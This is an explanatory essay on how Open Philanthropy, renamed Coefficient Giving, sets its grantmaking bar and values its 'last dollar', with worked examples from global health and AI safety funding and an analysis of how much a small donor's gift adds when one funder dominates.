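# Open Philanthropy's funding bar and the "last dollar" in AI safety giving

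## What a funding bar and a "last dollar" are

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation that advises wealthy donors on where their money will do the most good. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, and it also works on global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and scientific research. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They intend to spend nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped them give over $4 billion so far.

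Open Philanthropy's funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The last dollar is the least valuable dollar the organisation expects ever to give from its capital, whether now or decades from now. A dollar saved today is worth about as much as that last dollar, so a grant that does less good per dollar is not worth making. The bar also matters to smaller donors because it helps determine which projects the largest funder would have paid for without them.

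Both ideas come from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the health and poverty programmes with the most benefit per dollar. GiveWell and Good Ventures started Open Philanthropy as a partnership, and it became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and for years the chief executive, did most of the early public thinking about the last dollar before leaving in April 2024. Alexander Berger, the current chief executive, did much of the later work on the bar in global health.

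### Why the bar depends on grants nobody has found yet

A foundation that can save its money has to compare each grant with everything it might fund later, as well as with this year's other options. Suppose it has $100 million, and expects over its lifetime to find $40 million of grants that do ten units of good per million dollars, another $40 million that do five, and an unlimited supply that do two. The best plan is to fund the first two groups in full and put the remaining $20 million into the third, so its last dollar does good at a rate of two units per million. A grant available today at a rate of three is therefore worth making, even though the foundation's average is 6.4. If the foundation expected to find another $20 million of grants at five, the rate for its last dollar would rise to five, and it should turn down the same grant.

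Setting a bar is harder when money can be saved for later. Savings earn a return, but good opportunities may get scarcer as the world grows richer and other donors arrive. In 2021, Open Philanthropy modelled this problem for programmes like GiveWell's, with about fifty years to spend everything. The best course in the model was to spend about 9% of assets a year and let the bar fall by roughly 4% a year.

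### The 2015 rule and its reversal

Karnofsky laid out a first working rule, consisting of a budget and a benchmark, in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). The budget was 5% of available capital a year, the minimum that American law requires private foundations to pay out. That was also a fair guess at the real return on the couple's investments, so spending at that rate would keep the capital roughly constant while the staff learned the job.

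The benchmark was cash given directly to extremely poor people, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Karnofsky chose it because cash transfers could absorb very large sums at any point in the next couple of decades. Even if the search for better ideas went badly, the last dollar could always do at least as much good as a cash transfer. He assumed that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to a GiveDirectly recipient as to an average American, whose income was about 100 times higher. A grant to benefit Americans therefore had to produce more than $100 of benefit for each dollar spent, a "100x" return. He acknowledged that the standard might be too lax, but in 2015 he couldn't see where several billion dollars' worth of better opportunities would come from.

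In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, which GiveWell then rated as three to seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Taken alone, this view implied that Good Ventures should give those charities as little as possible, whereas the 2015 rule had implied giving them as much as the budget allowed.

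Karnofsky supported this with a deliberately rough calculation. He considered four ways Open Philanthropy might come to see better uses for billions of dollars. It might decide that the far future matters much more than it had assumed, or that animals do. An outstanding cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might turn out to need billions. Or something might turn up that nobody had thought of. He gave each a 10% chance, independent of the others, of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar given to the top charities. The chance that none of the four happens is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one does is about 34%. If a dollar given to the top charities today is worth 1, the last dollar is worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7, even if it does no good in the other 66% of cases.

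This calculation depends heavily on the four possibilities being independent. If they all succeed or all fail together, the chance of success is only 10%, and the last dollar is worth 0.5 plus 90% of the money's value if they fail. Saving then beats giving today only if that fallback value is more than about 0.56. If the top charities can still use the money later on the same terms, the total is 1.4 and saving is better. If only cash transfers are left, the total is between 0.63 and 0.8, and giving now is better.

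The possibilities are presumably neither fully independent nor fully correlated. A greater concern for future generations would strengthen the case for work on AI risk, so those two are linked, while the moral standing of chickens has little to do with either. If the fallback is worthless, the break-even point is a 20% chance of at least one success, so the conclusion holds even with a fair amount of correlation. It is more sensitive to the 10% figure, which Karnofsky offered only for illustration. At 5% each, still assuming independence, the sum gives 0.93, and the argument works only if the fallback has some value. Karnofsky described his own view as a "very tentative, unstable guess" and thought it had very limited use for deciding on particular grants.

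### Why Open Philanthropy did not follow the sum

Karnofsky recommended $50 million for GiveWell's top charities that year, much as before, mainly to avoid abrupt changes in funding. The most and the least he might recommend could differ by more than $100 million a year, and if a funder moved between them whenever it changed its mind, its grantees and other donors could not plan. He preferred to revisit allocations about once a year and to cut slowly. He was also uneasy about relying entirely on unconventional work. When such work looked extremely cost-effective to him, he worried that he was misguided in some basic way, and he did not trust himself to estimate the probability of that.

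Worldview diversification was a further reason, though it mattered more for the organisation's overall shape than for that $50 million. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined it as putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. His example was corporate campaigns that, by Open Philanthropy's estimate, spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Anyone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should think these campaigns about 10,000 times as good as GiveWell's top charity, while anyone who gives hens no moral weight should think them worthless. Few plausible values in between make the two comparable, so a funder that simply maximised the good it did would give its whole budget to one or the other, even though it cannot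 settle how much hens matter.

Karnofsky acknowledged a respectable case for putting all the money into the best worldview, since a funder that cares only about expected good should back its best guess. He favored diversifying because of diminishing returns. In a field like AI safety or animal welfare, he thought, ten times the money would do only about twice the good at the relevant margin. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all of it into the best yields 2 × 5 = 10. The argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. It also depends on the funder being large, and Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

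In 2018 Open Philanthropy replaced its single benchmark with a plan to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for deciding whether to spend now or save. It expected to put at least half into buckets judged by their effect on the long-term future, and about 10% into "straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommendations. Since then a grant for AI safety has had to compete with later grants for similar ends rather than with bed nets. Reductions in catastrophic risk are very hard to measure, so in that area Coefficient Giving relies more on judgement and on ranking grants against one another than on a number.

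### A bar with a number on it

In global health, Open Philanthropy measures its bar in multiples of 1x, the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, and an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Berger worked through an earlier version of this calculation in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. Average American income was about $34,000, compared with $290 for GiveDirectly's recipients. After 10% for overheads, the money needed to double one American's income for a year could double the incomes of about 106 recipients, which is where the 100x figure for cash transfers comes from.

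Berger argued that cash had become too easy a test. In 2015 GiveWell had three top charities that beat cash, with room for about $145 million more in funding. By the end of 2018 it had seven, with room for $290 million, at roughly five to fifteen times the value of cash. If Good Ventures could always give another dollar to these charities, the bar should be between 500x and 1,500x, and Berger settled on about 1,000x. Much of Open Philanthropy's other work looked weak by that standard. Staff had made rough advance estimates for 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research. All reached 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x. Berger suspected that even these estimates were too high, since the people who made them were already inclined to recommend the grants. Still, the dollar-weighted average was slightly above 1,000x because a few large grants raised it.

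The 2021 revision kept the bar at about 1,000x, but a grant could now clear it more easily. Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000. For GiveWell's mix of health and income benefits, that change alone would have raised the bar to about 1,300x. But Open Philanthropy also expected GiveWell to have twice as much money as it had forecast in 2019. In its model, the value of the marginal dollar is proportional to total funding raised to the power −0.375, so doubling the money multiplies that value by 2^−0.375, or about 0.77, which brings the bar back to about 1,000x. Because health benefits now counted for more, this bar was about 20% easier to clear than the 2019 one. Open Philanthropy was not confident that the 1,000x figure was right even to within a factor of two.

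The bar then rose, reaching between 1,100x and 1,200x in July 2022 and slightly over 2,000x a year later, when Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen gave three reasons for the increase. Assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. Global health would get less money than planned, partly because there were more opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. New programmes in areas such as air quality and aid policy had also found better grants, which raised the standard for all others. At 2,000x, a grant must save a year of healthy life for about $50.

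The bar constrains day-to-day spending less than this suggests. Around three-quarters of the in-house global health spending projected for 2024 came from budgets already promised to programme staff, and Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to fall below the bar. The bar mattered most in deciding whether to start new programmes and how much to give GiveWell.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives the more exact figure of 2,100x for 2023. It was published in December 2025, when the bar fell to roughly 2,000x. By then Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% in two years. The announcement also shows how imprecise these estimates are. GiveWell measures in multiples of its own benchmark, and when the two organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times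 as high as GiveWell's. A similar exercise in 2022 had found a gap of only 27%. Coefficient Giving adopted a "fudge factor" of 1.6 as a compromise and revised its view of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health. Although GiveWell's programmes had not changed, these two adjustments made them look 44% better than before.

### The commitments of 2026

On 23 July 2026 the bar fell by half, to about 1,000x, and the year's commitment to GiveWell rose from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason was that it expected much more money to come, from Good Ventures and from others. If later donors will fund the good opportunities anyway, the last dollar saved for them is worth less, so more grants are worth making today. Coefficient Giving warned that the expected money depended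 on some extremely volatile assets and might never arrive. It also thought that advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone so much richer that aid would matter less later.

GiveWell received so much of the increase because its opportunities lose value slowly as money is added. It mostly funds the direct delivery of health programmes, which can expand more readily than research or advocacy, so a lower bar allows much more spending. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, 1,000x corresponded to about 4.5 in GiveWell's units. GiveWell had already lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 that year, but was still turning away programmes that scored above 4.5. The sum was very large for GiveWell, which committed $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

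In July Coefficient Giving described the increase as a one-off surge. Four months later, Otis Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028, bringing the 2026–2028 total to $4.5 billion. Reid told other donors that more funding "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants". He still expected GiveWell to find far more highly cost-effective programmes than it could fund, so another donor's dollar would still do good, though less than it had a few years earlier.

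## How the bar for AI safety grants has been set

Coefficient Giving publishes no figure like 1,000x for AI safety. To calculate one, its staff would have to estimate how much each grant lowers the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and do the same for grants nobody has proposed yet. They have tried this more than once, but they set the bar adopted at the end of 2022 by ranking grants against one another and deciding how far down the list to fund.

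### A floor based on pandemic research

In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from January 2021, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described one attempt to put a number on the bar. She worked on what Open Philanthropy then called its longtermist giving, which meant grants to protect the long-run future, mainly by reducing the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster (existential risk). Cotra wanted to find a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single programme that could absorb as much money as Open Philanthropy might ever have without becoming much less effective.

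AI safety was unsuitable because the field was tiny and its research was mostly thinking, which cost little. Open Philanthropy had also judged climate change substantially less promising than AI or biosecurity. Cotra settled on biosecurity, where research is expensive and a large existing workforce could take on new projects.

The programme Cotra costed would speed up the response to new pathogens. At the time, it took between several months and a year to develop a vaccine or antiviral drug and start distributing it, and she thought heavy spending could cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money would go to vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, rapid sequencing at the site of an outbreak, faster drug design, and stockpiles. She assumed that humanity would gain this ability eventually anyway, and that philanthropy would only bring it forward, for example from 2041 to 2040,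 removing part of one year's existential risk from pandemics.

The result was about $200 trillion per world saved. In practice Open Philanthropy would spend billions, with each $20 billion reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Cotra thought this was quite good, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output.

Cotra meant the estimate as a floor. Open Philanthropy was deciding how to divide its capital, and it was far from obvious that longtermist work could use all of it. There was little reason to assign the extra billions to that work if they would achieve nothing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expected the real last dollar to do more good than she had estimated, because the money would be spread over several fields and AI risk looked more cost-effective than biosecurity. The estimate did not change immediate spending, which depended on finding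 enough suitable grantees.

A floor on the value of the last dollar is less helpful for deciding on a particular grant. A funder can reject any grant that falls below the floor, but a grant above it may still do less good than the last dollar. Critics therefore asked for an upper bound, since any grant that beat it would clearly be worth funding. One of them thought that even the projects Open Philanthropy was narrowly rejecting did far more good per dollar than a rate of $20 billion per 0.01 point. Another participant guessed that the next $10 billion might reduce existential risk by about 1%, which is 200 times cheaper, with much lower returns on the $90 billion after that.

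The floor did help with the comparison between longtermist giving and GiveWell's charities, but the answer depends on how much one values future people. Reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, in expectation. If that reduction costs $20 billion, each life saved costs $25,000, which one critic roughly estimates is five times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Longtermist giving looks far more favourable if one also counts the generations that extinction would prevent.

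### The pause and the ranking of grants

Open Philanthropy had to set a new bar quickly at the end of 2022. Its assets had fallen by about half during the year, largely because Meta's share price fell. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the Future Fund, through which FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major funder of work on AI and pandemics. According to Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without it, expected future funding for reducing catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

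Where data are poor, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done rises with the logarithm of total funding, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. Halving total funding therefore doubles the value of the next dollar, but raises it by only about 30% in the model for GiveWell's programmes described above, which has an exponent of −0.375. Under these formulas, doubling the bar should cut spending by half in catastrophic risk and by 84% in GiveWell's programmes. This fits Berger's explanation that global health should bear more of the cuts when assets fall because its opportunities cluster around the bar, while those in catastrophic risk range from far above it to far below.

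Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, when FTX's commitments made money look plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the purchase no longer met Open Philanthropy's higher bar, and it asked the owner to sell. Berger regretted that the purchase, which critics could mock as a castle, had damaged other people's reputations. But he did not think it was a problem in itself that the grant fell below a later bar. If all of a funder's old grants still qualify after its expected resources halve, it was spending too cautiously before.

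In November 2022 Karnofsky announced a pause on most new longtermist funding commitments. Longtermist funding covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Staff could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that were very likely to clear any new bar. The pause ended around the new year, and he explained the new bar in January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*.

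Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, using rough impact estimates and intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million to a project might do much more than the second.

Rankers were told to put one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Taken literally, this favours large grants. A $10 million grant that does nine units of good per million dollars would rank above a $100,000 grant that does ten units per million, even though the smaller grant does more good per dollar. Karnofsky later decided that good done per dollar was the right criterion, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway.

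They then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They compared the totals with estimates of sustainable spending and, using what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could also go ahead under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Staff were to bear in mind that Open Philanthropy might stop funding that tier if better opportunities kept appearing.

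Of the money Open Philanthropy itself had granted over the 18 months, about 40% would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable point estimate of the share that would have passed under the new rules. He stressed that the other 45% had not gone to bad grants, and he expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise because so many good projects had lost their other funder. These percentages depend heavily on decisions about a few large grants. One reader counted 142 grants worth about $235 million over the period, and the ten largest made up more than half of that money.

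### Why the tiers stayed private

The new bar was hard to state publicly because applying it meant judging whether a proposal was at least as good value as some of the weaker tier 4 grants, which only someone familiar with those grants could do. When a reader asked whether the marginal grant now did two or three times as much good as before, Karnofsky had no good answer. Open Philanthropy had ranked longtermist grants largely because they were hard to quantify.

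Another reader, who worked at the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship but wrote in a personal capacity, asked for the whole list. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's global health staff were open about their standards, which made it easier to judge whether a new health charity would find funding. A published list would let founders of biosecurity or AI projects judge their own chances, other donors look for good work that Open Philanthropy had missed, and critics check its reasoning.

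Others replied that people would treat the tiers as a ranking of organisations, although staff had assessed only particular grants. Most of the evidence behind each placement was private, and a single funding request might include activities in several tiers. Staff had also made the list hastily, presumably taking the most care near the cut-off, so one commenter suggested reading each placement as accurate to within one tier. Asking more than a hundred grantees for permission would take up senior people's time and might damage relations with some grantees.

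Removing names or telling each grantee its own tier in private would have partly solved some of these problems. People from Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and QURI, three organisations in the effective altruism community, said they would be happy for their tiers to be public. The head of the Atlas Fellowship also offered to make its tier public, but withdrew the offer for fear of misreadings and poor discussion. Private disclosure seems easier to justify, since it would have told grantees how likely they were to get further funding without creating a public ranking.

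### A bar derived from a budget

Karnofsky agreed that in theory a funder should set its bar by estimating how much each grant, present or future, would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe per dollar, and should make any grant that beats its last dollar. He had tried this and seen others try, but none of the results had persuaded him to depart from what he would have decided informally. Making the method good enough would take far more work, and he preferred that staff spend their time finding and assessing grants.

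Open Philanthropy chose a rate of spending that its capital could support, then used its ranking of grants to decide what to fund. Karnofsky used time horizons of 20 and 50 years and assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of the organisation's total funding. That share had been about 30% up to the end of 2022.

A funder that earns a real return *r* on its capital and wants to spend it all in *n* years can spend *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) of the initial capital each year. At a 5% return, this is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50. A funder that starts with $100 million and spends $8 million a year has $97 million left after the first year. The balance then falls by more each year because less money is left to earn a return, and almost nothing remains after year 20.

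Karnofsky noted that the choice between 20 and 50 years makes a fairly small difference to annual spending. He set the bar so that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. This implies a starting rate of around 4%, less than the assumed return, so the capital would have kept growing at first. He assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than the money for a few years and then at about the same pace, and that other funders would eventually arrive.

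A budget of this kind sets the right bar only if it divides the money well between years. The ranking shows which grants are the best use of this year's budget, but not whether the worst of them is better than something the funder could do with the money in 2035. Karnofsky's method relied on an assumption about that.

Short timelines, meaning forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive soon, are the strongest challenge to the assumption. In 2021 Cotra's median date for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was 2055, but by early 2023 she and many others expected it sooner. A reader asked why the AI part of the portfolio should not run out in five or ten years. By the same formula, that would mean spending 23% of the initial capital each year for five years, or 13% for ten, instead of 8%.

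Open Philanthropy answered that even someone whose median estimate for the arrival of powerful AI was well under 20 years might want to keep money for a "crunch time", when powerful AI is close enough for the best strategy to be much clearer. A 10–25% chance that powerful AI takes longer would also justify keeping some in reserve. Faster spending would make sense if the grants just below the bar were strong enough, but staff looked over the ranking and did not think they were.

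Cotra had expected something similar two years earlier, when she told 80,000 Hours that AI spending should probably peak roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, too little is known and there are too few people to fund. Later, the field may have so much money that each dollar matters less. On this view, it can be right to save for years and then spend very quickly, though a funder can easily miss the moment to switch.

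### Doubling the money without lowering the bar

At the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy had also begun reconsidering how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks, as it now called its longtermist work. Berger reported in March 2024 that the organisation had decided to keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it could find enough grants that met it.

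Berger thought this possible because the supply of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, as more people came to work on these risks. There were early signs of a slowdown, however. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move money to another area, and it had not decided which. It expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026.

One critic thought the plan was wildly conservative. The critic estimated that AI safety spending over the previous year was no more than $150 million, so doubling it would bring it to $300 million at most. If Open Philanthropy had more than $20 billion to give, that was at most 1.5% of its capital a year for what many people in the field considered the largest risk. Many of those who had thought most about timelines expected powerful AI within ten years. Even if only half the capital was available for such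 work, the rate would be 3%, still below the 5% return assumed in 2023.

Open Philanthropy replied that, for the time being, it lacked the staff to spend faster. This weakens the defence that there were too few good projects, since an organisation short of grantmakers will miss some grants that clear its bar. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy could also give away more money per hour of staff time.

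### The acceleration of 2026

Emily Oehlsen, who had moved from global health to lead Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work, described the growth in its grants in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 when she wrote.

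The grants have become much larger. The biggest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant nearly equalled the 2024 total. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Approvals have also become quicker, and a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

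Oehlsen gave two main reasons for the hurry. She thinks transformative AI may come within the next few years, given the progress of AI models, the spread of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of the leading AI companies and her own daily use of AI. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she considers money they receive now more valuable than money in two years. She also wants them to be ready to use the money that comes later.

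Both reasons imply a lower bar, since they make a dollar saved for later worth less. Coefficient Giving drew this conclusion for global health in July 2026, and Reid said in November that it and Good Ventures were speeding up their giving overall because they expected more money. Oehlsen said that Coefficient Giving was finding many opportunities it was excited about, but would keep turning down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. She did not say that the AI bar had fallen.

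More good projects could explain much of the increase. If the supply of grants above the old bar had kept growing by 50% a year from the 2024 level, funding all of them would have cost about $252 million in 2025 and $378 million in 2026. The supply would have had to grow almost sixfold in two years to reach $1 billion at an unchanged bar. That is more plausible than it sounds, because some good grants were probably waiting for staff to assess them, and Coefficient Giving now helps to create organisations itself, partly through Project Tailwind, its call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. Some of the commitments also cover several years, such as the $68 million that the research group Epoch AI will get over three years.

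But much of the new money is going to existing grantees for larger budgets, including computing power and higher salaries. In the 2023 ranking, the later parts of a grant often ranked lower because of diminishing returns. Unless these organisations' prospects have improved as fast as their budgets have grown, some of this money is probably funding things that would have missed the 2023 cut-off. The most likely explanation is that there are more good projects and the bar is also lower. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these has contributed, because Oehlsen didn't give a new cut-off or the share of past grants that would now qualify. She also didn't say how much capital the AI programme can draw on or how long it should last.

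The size of that capital may itself depend on AI. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote in March 2025 that Good Ventures was already approaching the rate of spending needed to use up its founders' wealth in their lifetimes, so the later acceleration presumably relies on a larger fortune, a shorter spending horizon or both. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and other AI safety funders are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. If so, a budget-based bar would fall during an AI boom and rise after a crash, much as it did in 2022. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might be tolerable, because safety funding could be much less valuable after such a crash.

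## What an extra donation adds when one funder dominates

Suppose an AI safety group needs $100,000 and a private donor provides it. If Coefficient Giving would have made the same grant, the group is no better off. Coefficient Giving keeps $100,000, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever it does with that money instead. This is displacement, or "funging" in the slang of effective altruism. Allowing for it, a donated dollar is worth

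d × L + (1 − d) × v

where d is the probability that the large funder would have filled the gap, L is the value of that funder's last dollar, and v is the value of a dollar to the project.

In an invented example, L is 1 and v is 3. If d is 0.8, the donated dollar is worth 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. If d is 0.1, it is worth 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8. The project is equally good in both cases, but the donor's money makes twice as much difference when d is 0.1.

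If v is only 0.5, below L, and the large funder would never have supported the project, the dollar is worth 0.5. The donor would do better to pay for something the large funder was certain to support, which is worth 1. With the same v but a d of 0.8, the gift is worth 0.9, because the large funder would probably have made this poor grant itself and can now use the money elsewhere. So high a d should be rare for such a project, since a careful funder seldom pays for projects below its own bar.

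A careful funder should also have already paid for anything worth three times its last dollar, so donors who think they have found such a project need to explain why it is still short of money. The law may stop the funder from paying, or its staff may not have heard of the project or had time to assess it. Staff may also have assessed it and thought it weak, in which case donors should lower their own estimate. If a donor puts v at 3, the funder puts it at 0.5, and the donor thinks both figures are equally likely to be right, the expected value is 1.75.

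L may also be lower for the donor than for the funder. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes an effort to make the next dollar equally valuable within each cause and sometimes across causes, so money freed in AI safety may end up paying for malaria nets. If a donor values that use at 0.2, the gift worth 1.4 in the first example is worth 0.76. If the freed money stays unspent until it is too late to matter, the gift is worth 0.6. At d = 0.1 these changes hardly matter, and the gift is still worth at least 2.7.

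### The dispute over GiveWell's charities

The early debate about displacement concerned global health. Good Ventures had chosen not to fill the whole funding gap of GiveWell's top charities, leaving part of it to other donors. Karnofsky explained that Good Ventures would keep the money for the best opportunities it could find later. He guessed at the time that the existing opportunities were better, but he held this view very weakly.

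In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 2*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman examined one defence of this policy, that Good Ventures had better uses for its money than other donors had for theirs. The bold version of this claim is that Good Ventures' other uses for a dollar beat the top charities, so L is greater than v. The mild version is that the charities beat Good Ventures' other uses, which in turn beat what ordinary donors would otherwise do with their money.

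If the bold claim is true, Good Ventures should give the top charities nothing. Hoffman found the claim plausible but noted that Open Philanthropy did not make it. Karnofsky's 2016 guess about the last dollar was close to the claim, but he was too unsure of his guess to act on it fully.

The mild claim implies that Good Ventures should pay as little as possible, so that others pay more. Hoffman objected that this treats other donors as opponents and puts GiveWell, their supposedly neutral adviser, on the large funder's side. He also doubted that small donors had such poor alternatives. They could take unpaid leave to volunteer or support a talented friend in need, and a foundation would struggle to assess either option. He accepted that some might instead give to a much less effective charity or spend the money on themselves.

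Hoffman's main argument concerned how long a large funder takes to spend its money. A funder with $10 billion that can assess only $100 million of grants a year needs a century. If the value of giving falls by 2% a year, the final grants must be more than seven times as good as what other donors could do today. At 5% a year, they must be almost 170 times as good. These figures assume that the decline is net of investment returns and that the funder never speeds up. Good Ventures has sped up a great deal since, so its last dollar now seems likely to be spent sooner.

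The 2016 update attracted little public discussion. One reader tried to start a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum and got a single reply. It said that a funder that might be badly mistaken should test its main beliefs early and influence other people mainly by sharing information. Holding back money to make others give conflicts with the second part of that advice, because it influences them through financial pressure.

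Holding back can also leave a good project unfunded if two funders each expect the other to pay. Lightcone Commons, a platform started in 2026 by the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, is meant to prevent this. Evaluators assess the projects, and funders who want to support the same one can share the cost without committing money in advance.

### Where the largest funder leaves gaps

In AI safety, the clearest cases of low displacement (low d) came from Good Ventures' decisions. In 2024 it stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and organisations close to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many think tanks outside the United States were also unwilling to rely on an American foundation. Donors who valued this work then had less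 reason to worry that their gifts would only replace money from Good Ventures.

In early 2025, someone who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, estimated that these groups had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic funding for AI safety. In the fund's latest round, they seemed to face a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. The recommender based this judgement on reading applications and published no calculation. The round gave out more than $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left funding gaps.

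Open Philanthropy's two formulas for diminishing returns offer a rough check on the estimate. If funding falls to a quarter of its previous level, the next dollar becomes four times as valuable under the logarithmic formula and 1.7 times as valuable under the formula for GiveWell's programmes. The estimate is therefore believable, provided that the groups' income fell roughly in line with the money available to them.

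Other donors may still fund work that Good Ventures refuses. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff said around the end of 2024 that they regularly found other donors for right-of-centre groups but lacked promising projects. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. That share has since fallen. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, more than twice as much as the year before. Moskovitz was among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, so the limits Good Ventures set in 2024 on what it would fund may have changed.

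Political work is a more lasting funding gap. An American private foundation cannot give to election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, while individuals can do both. In 2026 one advocate of such giving, who was also starting a service to advise donors, argued that research charities had plenty of money but lobbying groups did not. But d has to include every other funder, and new ones have arrived. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A group that campaigns against AI companies could hardly take that money, so a private donation is more likely to add to its funding, though this doesn't show that its campaign does any good.

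Large funders also miss small projects. The same Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender thought they were most likely to miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, individuals, and urgent requests. A small donor can act like an angel investor, paying for a group's first months and then introducing it to Coefficient Giving. If the group would not have started without that money, the donor also deserves some credit for the larger grants that follow.

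However, there may be few such projects. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving in that area. But when the staff looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Small donors also compete with Manifund, a platform that lets individual grantmakers choose what to fund. It made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000.

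### What independence is worth

Sometimes a donation brings in the large funder's money instead of displacing it. Many of Coefficient Giving's main AI safety grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to a share c of its budget, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another c / (1 − c) dollars from Good Ventures. That is about 67 cents if the limit is 40%, and a dollar if it is 50%.

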